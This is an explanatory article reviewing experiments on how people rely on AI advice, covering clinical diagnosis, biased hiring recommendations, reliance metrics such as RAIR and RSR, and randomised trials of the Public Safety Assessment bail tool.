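A test starts with the people who would use the tool, or trainees similar to them, and a realistic version of their task. The testers collect cases that span the range of the tool's behaviour, from those where it excels to those where it struggles or fails. They also need a measure of performance, such as the gap between the nurses' ratings of the two kinds of patient, and a measure of challenge, which in the nursing study was how misleading the prediction was.

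Participants then work through the cases with and without the tool, and the testers plot performance against how difficult the cases are. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the result a joint performance graph. If the line slopes down gently, people cope reasonably well as the cases get harder. A sudden drop is a sign of what the researchers call brittleness, where performance collapses under difficult conditions. The graph is also meant to support predictions about cases outside the test.

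The organisation then decides whether to accept the tool, reject it or invest in improving it. The researchers warn against simply patching each failure, because no test finds every weakness and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather designers focus on helping people notice failures and recover from them.

A single average would hide most of the harm from misleading predictions. Suppose a tool gives good predictions in nine cases out of ten, which improves nurses' performance by 60%, and a misleading one in the tenth, which worsens it by 110%. The average is still an improvement of 43%. A hospital might reasonably buy the tool on that basis, but it would first want to know about the misleading predictions and check that nurses had another way of catching them.

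The method's inventors acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone and takes considerable expertise. They are working on software and a guide to make it easier. The evidence that it helps organisations make better decisions comes mainly from the laboratory that created it, where most projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. Extrapolation is also risky, because a line that slopes gently across the tested cases may drop sharply just beyond them.

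### Biased recommendations in hiring

In medicine, an experimenter can usually tell which answer is wrong. This is harder in hiring, because several candidates may be equally good, and a biased tool can do harm through a long series of choices that each look reasonable.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow wrong AI advice. It used 528 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants were not professional recruiters, although some had hiring experience. In each of four rounds, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white men, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to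 disguise the study's purpose and check whether participants were paying attention. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated race.

In the first round, participants had no AI advice. In the others, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control the bias. They set the moderate level by having three real language models (E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) rank résumés against job descriptions. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

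Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose a majority of one race. The table shows the share of rounds in which that majority was white, for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
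| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its own. They resisted severe bias a little, and somewhat more for low-status jobs, where 85% favoured white candidates if the AI always did and 14% if it never did. Participants who considered the recommendations poor still followed them to some extent, so, like the pilots in the fire-warning trial, they did not act entirely in line with their stated opinion. When a severely biased AI favoured other candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates than they were without AI.

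The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The experiment gives little reason to expect such a review to remove bias, but it doesn't show that reviewers would pass over a better candidate on an AI's recommendation. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker, and only the researchers could see the pattern across all the choices. A manager choosing between a strong candidate and a weak one might behave differently.

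Participants may also have been less careful than people with a real vacancy to fill. Wilson and colleagues collected 2,300 rounds from 575 people. They discarded 345 rounds, or 15%, because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in some of the recommendations. Lead author Kyra Wilson sees a "bright side" in the results, since people who received neutral advice also made neutral choices. If reviewers copy the tool's recommendations, correcting its bias should also remove much of theirs.

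### Remedies

Training is an obvious response to over-reliance, and the EU's AI Act takes a related approach by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The doctors in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Training may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has a similar limitation, since all 60 doctors in that trial had received some training. Skitka's flight experiment is a more direct test, and it found that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

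Explanations have done little to stop clinicians from following wrong predictions in these experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In the Ohio State study, the annotations were a kind of explanation, and on their own they influenced participants in the same directions as the predictions, but more weakly. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even where the highlighted data contradicted it. The presence of the prediction, which participants saw as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away", Rayo said.

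Other results are more mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and other work suggesting that explanations are more useful when the task is difficult. An explanation can help only if the reader can tell from it that the model has made a mistake. Otherwise, it adds to what they have to read and may give them another reason to agree with the model.

Confidence signals produced a better result, though the evidence is a single trial. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to evaluate six vignettes with either ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone or the same recommendations and a "nudge", a small change to the display that leaves people free to decide as they like. Three of the six recommendations contained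 deliberate, clinically significant errors, this time for both groups.

The nudge showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation carried a confidence rating and a coloured light. Under the planned rules on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a registry site that lists the trial under the same title, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, an average rating of 75% would produce a red light and an average of 90% an orange one.

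Doctors who had the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The nudge helped, but its true benefit could be very small or quite large. We also can't tell how much of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial it would recover. The two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT, and the second had no group with error-free advice.

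It is also unclear why the nudge helped. Doctors received both parts together, so either might have caused the improvement. The coloured light also gave them new information, in effect a second opinion from three models, so they may have scored higher because they knew more rather than because they had become more critical. The score combined all six vignettes, so it does not show whether doctors accepted fewer wrong recommendations or more right ones.

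The light may also be less reliable for errors that models make on their own. The researchers altered the recommendations to make them wrong, and other models may find inserted errors fairly easy to spot. Models can share a mistake, especially when one of the raters also wrote the advice, as GPT-5.1 did here. An error that all three raters shared might well get an orange or green light, which would make it more convincing.

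Another proposal is that people should decide before they see the advice. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) makes this case in its title, but it is an opinion piece, not a trial. The idea fits Bainbridge's point that someone monitoring a machine needs some basis for disagreeing with it. Recording the first answer would also let an employer see how often the advice changed someone's mind, and in which direction. But deciding first would take more time, and people who have committed to an answer may cling to it when the advice is right. Doctors in both of Qazi's trials could open the recommendations whenever they chose, so some may have decided first. Because the researchers did not assign anyone to do so, the results can't show whether it helps.

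The possible remedy in the hiring experiment was an implicit association test, a sorting task that uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and status. Some employers already use such tests in bias training. The University of Washington reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants took the test before screening résumés, but the paper's evidence is weaker. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the follow-up comparisons between individual conditions was significant. The effect was also measured by how closely choices matched racial stereotypes, not by how closely people followed the AI. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

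### From the laboratory to the workplace

The systems in these experiments range from a fake AI product to ChatGPT-5.1, and stronger models have since appeared. This matters less than it would in a test of the models' ability, because the experimenters planted the errors or set the bias themselves and measured how people responded. A better model does not directly change how people respond to a mistake, but it does make fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to recognise.

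The planted error rates were high, at half the recommendations for the doctors who received flawed advice and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study. In practice, the number of people harmed depends on both how often the advice is wrong and how often users follow it when it is. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors accept half of those errors, one decision in a hundred goes wrong because of deference. The experiments help estimate how often users follow wrong advice, but not how often tools give it in practice. The error rate may also affect deference. Doctors may start to check everything after noticing one obvious error in a 75-minute session, or stop checking after seeing hundreds of correct recommendations, so deference in practice could be either lower or higher than in these trials.

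Nobody's health or job was at stake in these experiments. A doctor reading a vignette cannot examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and has no other patients waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on LLM-based diagnostic support comes from written vignettes or structured tasks rather than consultations in which doctors are still gathering information. The samples were also small. A study with 22 doctors in each group can detect a large average effect but cannot reliably show which kinds of doctor are most at risk, and the 12 licensed nurses in the Ohio State study are too few to show whether qualified staff respond as students do.

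By contrast, one trial with real patients found little sign that doctors directly adopted a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on PreA, a chatbot that assisted medical consultations. To check for direct adoption, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors follow wrong advice. If the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who accepted everything it wrote could produce much the same notes as one who reached the same conclusions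 alone, and a few harmful errors would be hard to detect among many ordinary consultations.

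## Measuring the person and the system together

Comparing how often people are right with and without an AI tool measures only the difference between the errors the tool corrects and the errors it introduces. If doctors using a tool correct 15 wrong answers in every 100 cases and abandon three right ones, their accuracy rises by 12 percentage points. It rises by the same amount if they correct 12 and abandon none, but in the first case three patients are worse off because their doctor consulted the tool.

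To separate the two effects, researchers need to know each person's answer before seeing the advice, the advice itself, and the person's final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, and researchers do not agree on what to call them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, lists the labels side by side. For example, switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

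### Two rates, for right advice and for wrong

A framework that Schemmer and colleagues published in 2023 concentrates on cases where following the advice could make the difference between a right and a wrong decision. It has two rates:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person adopted the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the original answer.

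Someone who always copies the tool has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. Someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied both rates to 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone. Then they saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that looks up and cites medical texts. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong advice came from CORA's own mistakes.

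Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published figures are enough to work out the full pattern of changes.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

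RAIR is 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR is 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. Physicians kept almost two-thirds of the right answers that CORA contradicted, so they were not simply copying it. Of the 23 right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones, 17 were changed after wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, and the physician may have slipped or overthought the question.

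The study had no group that simply thought about each question twice, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering. The last row of the table suggests this effect was small. Physicians fixed none of the 44 mistakes they shared with CORA, and they should have fixed a few if a second look were enough.

The two rates are almost identical, but physicians rejected right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, because CORA was right in most of the disagreements. A physician who copied all of CORA's answers would have been right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians did with its help, but would have caught none of CORA's mistakes and had an RSR of zero. The rates measure how people respond to advice, and someone still has to decide how much rejecting right advice matters compared with giving up a right answer.

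### When a citation seems to support the answer

Both rates changed a great deal with what physicians thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When no citation seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians gave up their first answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was right and 8% of those where it was wrong, so they were telling good advice from bad fairly well. When a citation did seem to support it, those figures rose to 77% and 65%, so physicians were much easier to persuade, and whether CORA was right made little difference.

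Physicians had reason to take the citations seriously. Among the disagreements in which one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). But a cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

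These results do not prove that the citations caused the deference. The study did not randomly assign good or bad citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already unsure of her answer may have read the passage more generously and might have changed her mind anyway. The 35% figure is also based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose settling the question with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic.

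*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, and a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise (the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1% to 25%), but their direction matches the dermatology result. An evaluator who reported only RAIR would have recommended the examples without accounting for the fall in RSR.

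### Twelve harmful errors out of how many?

A small number of harmful errors can look reassuring or alarming depending on the total it is divided by. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, a model that analyzes microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model's prediction, with four weeks between the two readings, for a total of 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

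The researchers report 12 cases of what they call strict harm, in which the pathologist was right without the model but adopted its wrong prediction when using it. That is 0.2% of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. But this kind of harm is possible only when the model is wrong and the pathologist was right without it. The model was wrong in 120 diagnoses, and in 86 of those the pathologist was also wrong without it. Strict harm therefore occurred in 12 of the 34 cases where it was possible.

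| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful adoptions among all assisted diagnoses | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Harmful adoptions where the model was wrong | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Harmful adoptions where the model was wrong and the pathologist was right without it | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| Final diagnoses that matched the model's error | 93 of 120 | 78% |

All four figures are correct. A hospital estimating how many patients this error would affect needs the 0.2%, but that figure depends on the model staying as accurate as it was in the trial. If the model were wrong in 10% of cases at another hospital and pathologists responded the same way, the share would be about 1%. The 35% is a better guide to whether pathologists work as a safeguard. It corresponds to an RSR of 22 out of 34, or 65%, almost the same as in dermatology. RAIR was 473 out of 797, or 59%.

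The 78% is the easiest figure to misread. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, distinguishes "accept-on-wrong", agreeing with a wrong prediction, from "changed-to-wrong", giving up a right judgement for a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. Of the 93 diagnoses that matched the model's errors, 81 came from pathologists who also got the case wrong without the model. Three of the four tasks had only two answers, so on those tasks a pathologist who made her own mistake on a case the model got wrong would automatically have matched its answer.

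The similarity between the two RSRs is probably partly luck. Every pathologist read every case, so the 120 wrong predictions come from only 15 cases, and a different 15 might have given a very different rate. Half the pathologists also read each case with the model first and without it a month later, so their unaided reading only estimates what they would have thought before seeing the model's prediction. People do not always give the same answer twice. In 20 other instances, pathologists were right without the model and wrong with it even though the model was right. Some of the 12 harmful adoptions may reflect the same inconsistency.

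All 120 wrong predictions fell in the roughly one-third of cases where the model was least confident. The pathologists never saw its confidence, so they could not tell which predictions to check most carefully.

RSR is harder to measure with a more accurate model, because the model makes fewer mistakes for people to resist. The trials with planted errors avoid this problem. Researchers who study bail have a different one. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, so they need a separate statistical method.

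Ordinary clinic records are seldom enough to calculate either rate. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers a study of 102,059 virtual consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Nobody had recorded what they thought before they saw the list, so they may have checked everything and usually agreed, or they may have picked something from the list without checking.

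### What an ideal decision-maker could have achieved

RAIR and RSR are calculated using the correct answers, which people don't have when they decide. If the tool is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case, following it is sensible, but doing so will lead to an error one time in ten. It may therefore be impossible for anyone to score 100% on both rates.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree:

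γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

They then split the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits agency disagrees with the fraud tool on 100 files. In 60 of them, the records are complete and the tool has a 90% chance of being right. In the other 40, records are missing and the chance is 25%. Each judgment is either right or wrong, so hers is right whenever the tool's is wrong. She follows the tool on 50 of the complete files and 20 of the incomplete ones.

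| Strategy | Complete files on which the tool wins | Incomplete files on which the tool wins | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust herself | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Always follow the tool | 60 | 40 | 64 |
| What she does | 50 | 20 | 66 |
| Best possible while following the tool 70 times | 60 | 10 | 79 |
| Best possible | 60 | 0 | 84 |

She does slightly better than the tool alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But an ideal decision-maker would get 84 right, so she has made only two of the 20 extra right decisions that were possible. She loses five (84 − 79) by following the tool 70 times when 60 would have been best, and another 13 (79 − 66) by following it on the wrong files. As shares of the 20, her reliance loss is 25% and her discrimination loss is 65%.

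A manager who saw only that she followed the tool too often might tell her to trust it less. If she then stopped following it on ten files picked at random, she would follow it the ideal number of times but get about four fewer decisions right, because most of the files on which she follows it have no missing records. If she were taught instead to trust herself whenever records are missing, she would get ten more decisions right. The ideal decision-maker in this example has an RAIR of 84% and an RSR of 83%, and still makes 16 errors that nobody with the same information could avoid.

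Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did over-rely on it, but that this lowered their performance much less than misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. An explanation that only made them more sceptical in general would have fixed the smaller problem.

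Another of the experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their opinions. Even with the AI's help, people could hardly have beaten the AI working alone, so the experiment was badly suited to testing whether people and AI complement each other.

Jessica Hullman, one of the framework's creators, and her colleagues argue that to calculate a best decision, researchers must specify the outcome that matters, how the cases arise, what participants can choose, what information they have, and how each choice scores against each outcome. If any of these is missing, there is no well-defined best answer, and calling a participant's behaviour over-reliance is partly a matter of opinion. In the hiring experiment, for example, the candidates were equally qualified,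 so no single choice was a mistake.

One weakness of the framework is that someone has to estimate how good the ideal decision-maker would be. When cases consist of text, almost every one is unique, so nobody can directly measure how often the AI would be right on similar cases. The main results assume that the ideal decision-maker could tell which side was right in each case, which overestimates how well it could do. A more cautious method that groups similar cases led to the same conclusions. The scoring rule is also a moral choice. The example above treats a missed fraud and a wrongly stopped payment as equally bad, but the stopped payment may be worse if it leaves a family unable to pay its rent.

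### The person alone and the AI alone

A full comparison includes how well the person and the AI each do alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) shows why the AI-alone figure matters. In this trial, 50 American doctors were given up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources such as medical reference sites, and half had only the conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

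GPT-4's solo score of 92% raises the question of why doctors gained so little from using the model. Without that score, the natural conclusion would have been that the model had little to offer. The doctors may have seen good advice and rejected it. But they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had carefully developed the one for GPT-4's solo attempts, so many doctors may never have seen answers that good. The solo score also came from only three runs through the cases.

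In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Their trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, randomly assigned 70 doctors either to see the AI's opinion before forming their own or to answer first and consult it afterwards. According to the preprint, doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with a baseline of 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 90% according to the preprint's summary and 87% according to its results section, and neither figure differed significantly from the doctors' scores with AI.

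This trial also bears on the proposal that people should decide before they see the advice. The overall difference between deciding first and seeing the advice first was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better. This is evidence against the proposal when the advice is mostly good, but we can infer little from it about how either order would work when the advice is bad. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, the third that Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and others also found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made a prediction first and people who did not.

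When doctors answered first, their answers may have influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it was using that answer anyway, which would make its second opinion less valuable. The 75% baseline is also imperfect. It comes from the first answers of the same doctors who later consulted the AI, so their improvement includes any gain from a second attempt.

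Newer results follow the same pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with help from a language model included the right diagnosis in their top three far more often than those without it, but GPT-5 alone did even better.

| Trial | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
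| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Nephrology | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| PulmoFoundation | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |

Each row uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. In every row, the person with AI scored higher than the person alone and lower than the AI alone. Chance could explain the difference from the person alone in Goh and colleagues' trial, and the difference from the AI alone in Everett and colleagues'. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 that also found clinicians did better on average with language models than without them on several diagnostic measures, although the effects varied and many of the studies were at risk of bias.

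In most of these trials, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work, so the results don't show that the person should step aside. The choice of questions could also favour the software. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had found enough evidence in its library, fewer than half of those they had collected. Removing the physicians would also have let through the 31 errors they caught. The case for keeping a person depends on how serious those errors are and whether a cheaper check would catch them.

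Averages can also hide differences between people. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists whose average accuracy did not improve with AI, largely because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, warned that giving everyone the same tool could help some clinicians and harm others. In the PulmoFoundation trial, all eight pathologists improved, but the junior ones gained 12.5 points and the senior ones 4.4.

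### Outside the count

Even a complete set of these measures, like a simple error count, would not show who is accountable for a bad decision. Lee proposes also counting how often people act to keep a system in check, such as by escalating a case or reversing a decision. These counts would show whether anyone used the procedures, but not whether anyone had to explain the outcome to the patient.

RSR can also stay constant while a profession loses its skill. Physicians were right on their own in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, and they held firm in 31 of those. If, after years of using it, they were right on their own in only 24 of the 92 and held firm in 16 of those, RSR would rise slightly, to 67%, but they would catch about half as many errors. Detecting this requires testing people without the tool from time to time, as well as measuring how they respond to it.

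Better decisions may not quickly lead to better outcomes. In a large trial described in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

The rates cover only cases that reach a person, so they miss a job applicant whom software rejects before a recruiter opens the file. An organisation could raise its RSR by sending reviewers only the cases where mistakes are easy to spot, and the calculation would leave out everyone else.

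## Field experiments in courts and public agencies

A judge who sets bail can learn about only one kind of mistake. Police and court records show when a defendant she released commits a crime, but they can't show whether someone she kept in jail would have caused no trouble if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decisions they want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can observe.

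Counting only visible mistakes would favour strict judges. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit a crime if released.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 90 | 50 |
| Released, then committed a crime (visible) | 15 | 5 |
| Detained, but would have committed no crime (hidden) | 5 | 35 |
| All mistakes | 20 | 40 |

The strict judge seems three times as careful but makes twice as many mistakes. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by using cases with known answers. Researchers who study real courts need to either find a comparison in which the hidden mistakes cancel out or estimate those mistakes.

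### A randomised trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the bail tool whose thresholds Wang and colleagues criticised, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Over two and a half years, half of all eligible defendants received an assessment at their first court appearance, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

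The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and adds a flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores and the flag into a recommendation. A signature bond releases the defendant without a deposit, while cash bail requires a deposit before release. Some defendants pay cash bail and are released, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked for them to be held.

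*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The software calculated a recommendation for every defendant, even when the judge never saw it, so the data show how often the judge would have agreed anyway. The counts below come from an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

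| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |
| Departed from the recommendation | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). This changed who had to pay cash bail more than how many people did. The judge still rejected almost half of the cash-bail recommendations, whereas participants in the hiring experiment followed even a severely biased AI about 90% of the time.

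### Comparing mistakes that nobody can see

Whether those changes were improvements depends partly on hidden mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision a false negative if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends. It is a false positive if she sets cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. False positives are hidden, but every defendant who would not offend ends up either as a false positive or as a true negative, someone who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble:

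true negatives + false positives = everyone who would not offend

Because the assignment was random, the right-hand side should be the same, apart from chance, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. So if the PSA adds ten true negatives, it must remove ten false positives.

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and the judge gives signature bonds in 750 of them. Without the PSA, 180 of those 750 people offend and 570 do not. With it, 170 offend and 580 do not. The PSA has prevented ten false negatives and ten false positives, so the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes. We can measure this improvement without knowing how many false positives remain among the 250 people with cash bail.

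In the trial, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to false negatives, false positives or total mistakes in predicting new crime, either overall or within the race and sex groups the researchers examined. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, so the result is more informative than a null finding from a very small trial.

New mistakes could still have cancelled out corrected ones. The judge's agreement with the PSA rose by the equivalent of about 53 of the 948 cases in which she saw it. The trial cannot show how many defendants were worse off as a result, because nobody recorded what she would have decided in each case without the PSA.

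### The score on its own

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decisions, but its data give some information about how those decisions would have turned out. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, researchers can see whether the defendant offended, and so whether the stricter recommendation was justified. When the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, they cannot see whether the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, so they calculate the range of results consistent with the missing outcomes. The range is fairly informative because most disagreements were of the first kind (195 of the 284 in cases where the judge did not see the PSA).

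Following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) automatically would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail, but it is less clear whether it would have produced more mistakes in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied how bad unnecessary cash bail (a false positive) is relative to a signature bond followed by a new crime (a false negative), using weights from 0.01 to 100. The data favour the unaided judge only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that the comparison is inconclusive, though the data did not favour the PSA at any weight they tried. The abstract's statement that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse performance is therefore stronger than the overall result supports. For non-white arrestees, however, the PSA alone made significantly more mistakes in total.

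The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model much weaker than current ones. It too was harsher than the judge and would have set more unnecessary cash bail. The comparison was partly one of unequal information, because the model had only a short list of facts and nothing from the hearing, while the judge had the whole case.

They then looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when the risks of missing court and of a new crime were both relatively high and the violence flag was on. Even this rule would have reduced the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

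These results come from about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final results. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, so the comparison is fair but provides little evidence about other judges. A judge who has read hundreds of assessments may also start weighing the same factors in cases without one, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it is.

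The analysis also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption fails if hearing about a favourable assessment changes how defendants behave after release. PBS Wisconsin reported a hearing in the county at which the presiding official, Asmus, called the case "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said in front of the defendant that he would go along with the assessment. But a single remark is no reason to think that this happened often.

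In January 2020, the county began supplying the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, four years before Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) submitted *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the trial's final report.

### When Kentucky told judges what to do

A risk assessment tool can give a prediction, such as "moderate risk", or a recommendation, such as "don't require money bail", which depends on how much risk somebody has decided to accept. Most tools introduce both at once, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case in which the recommendation came later.

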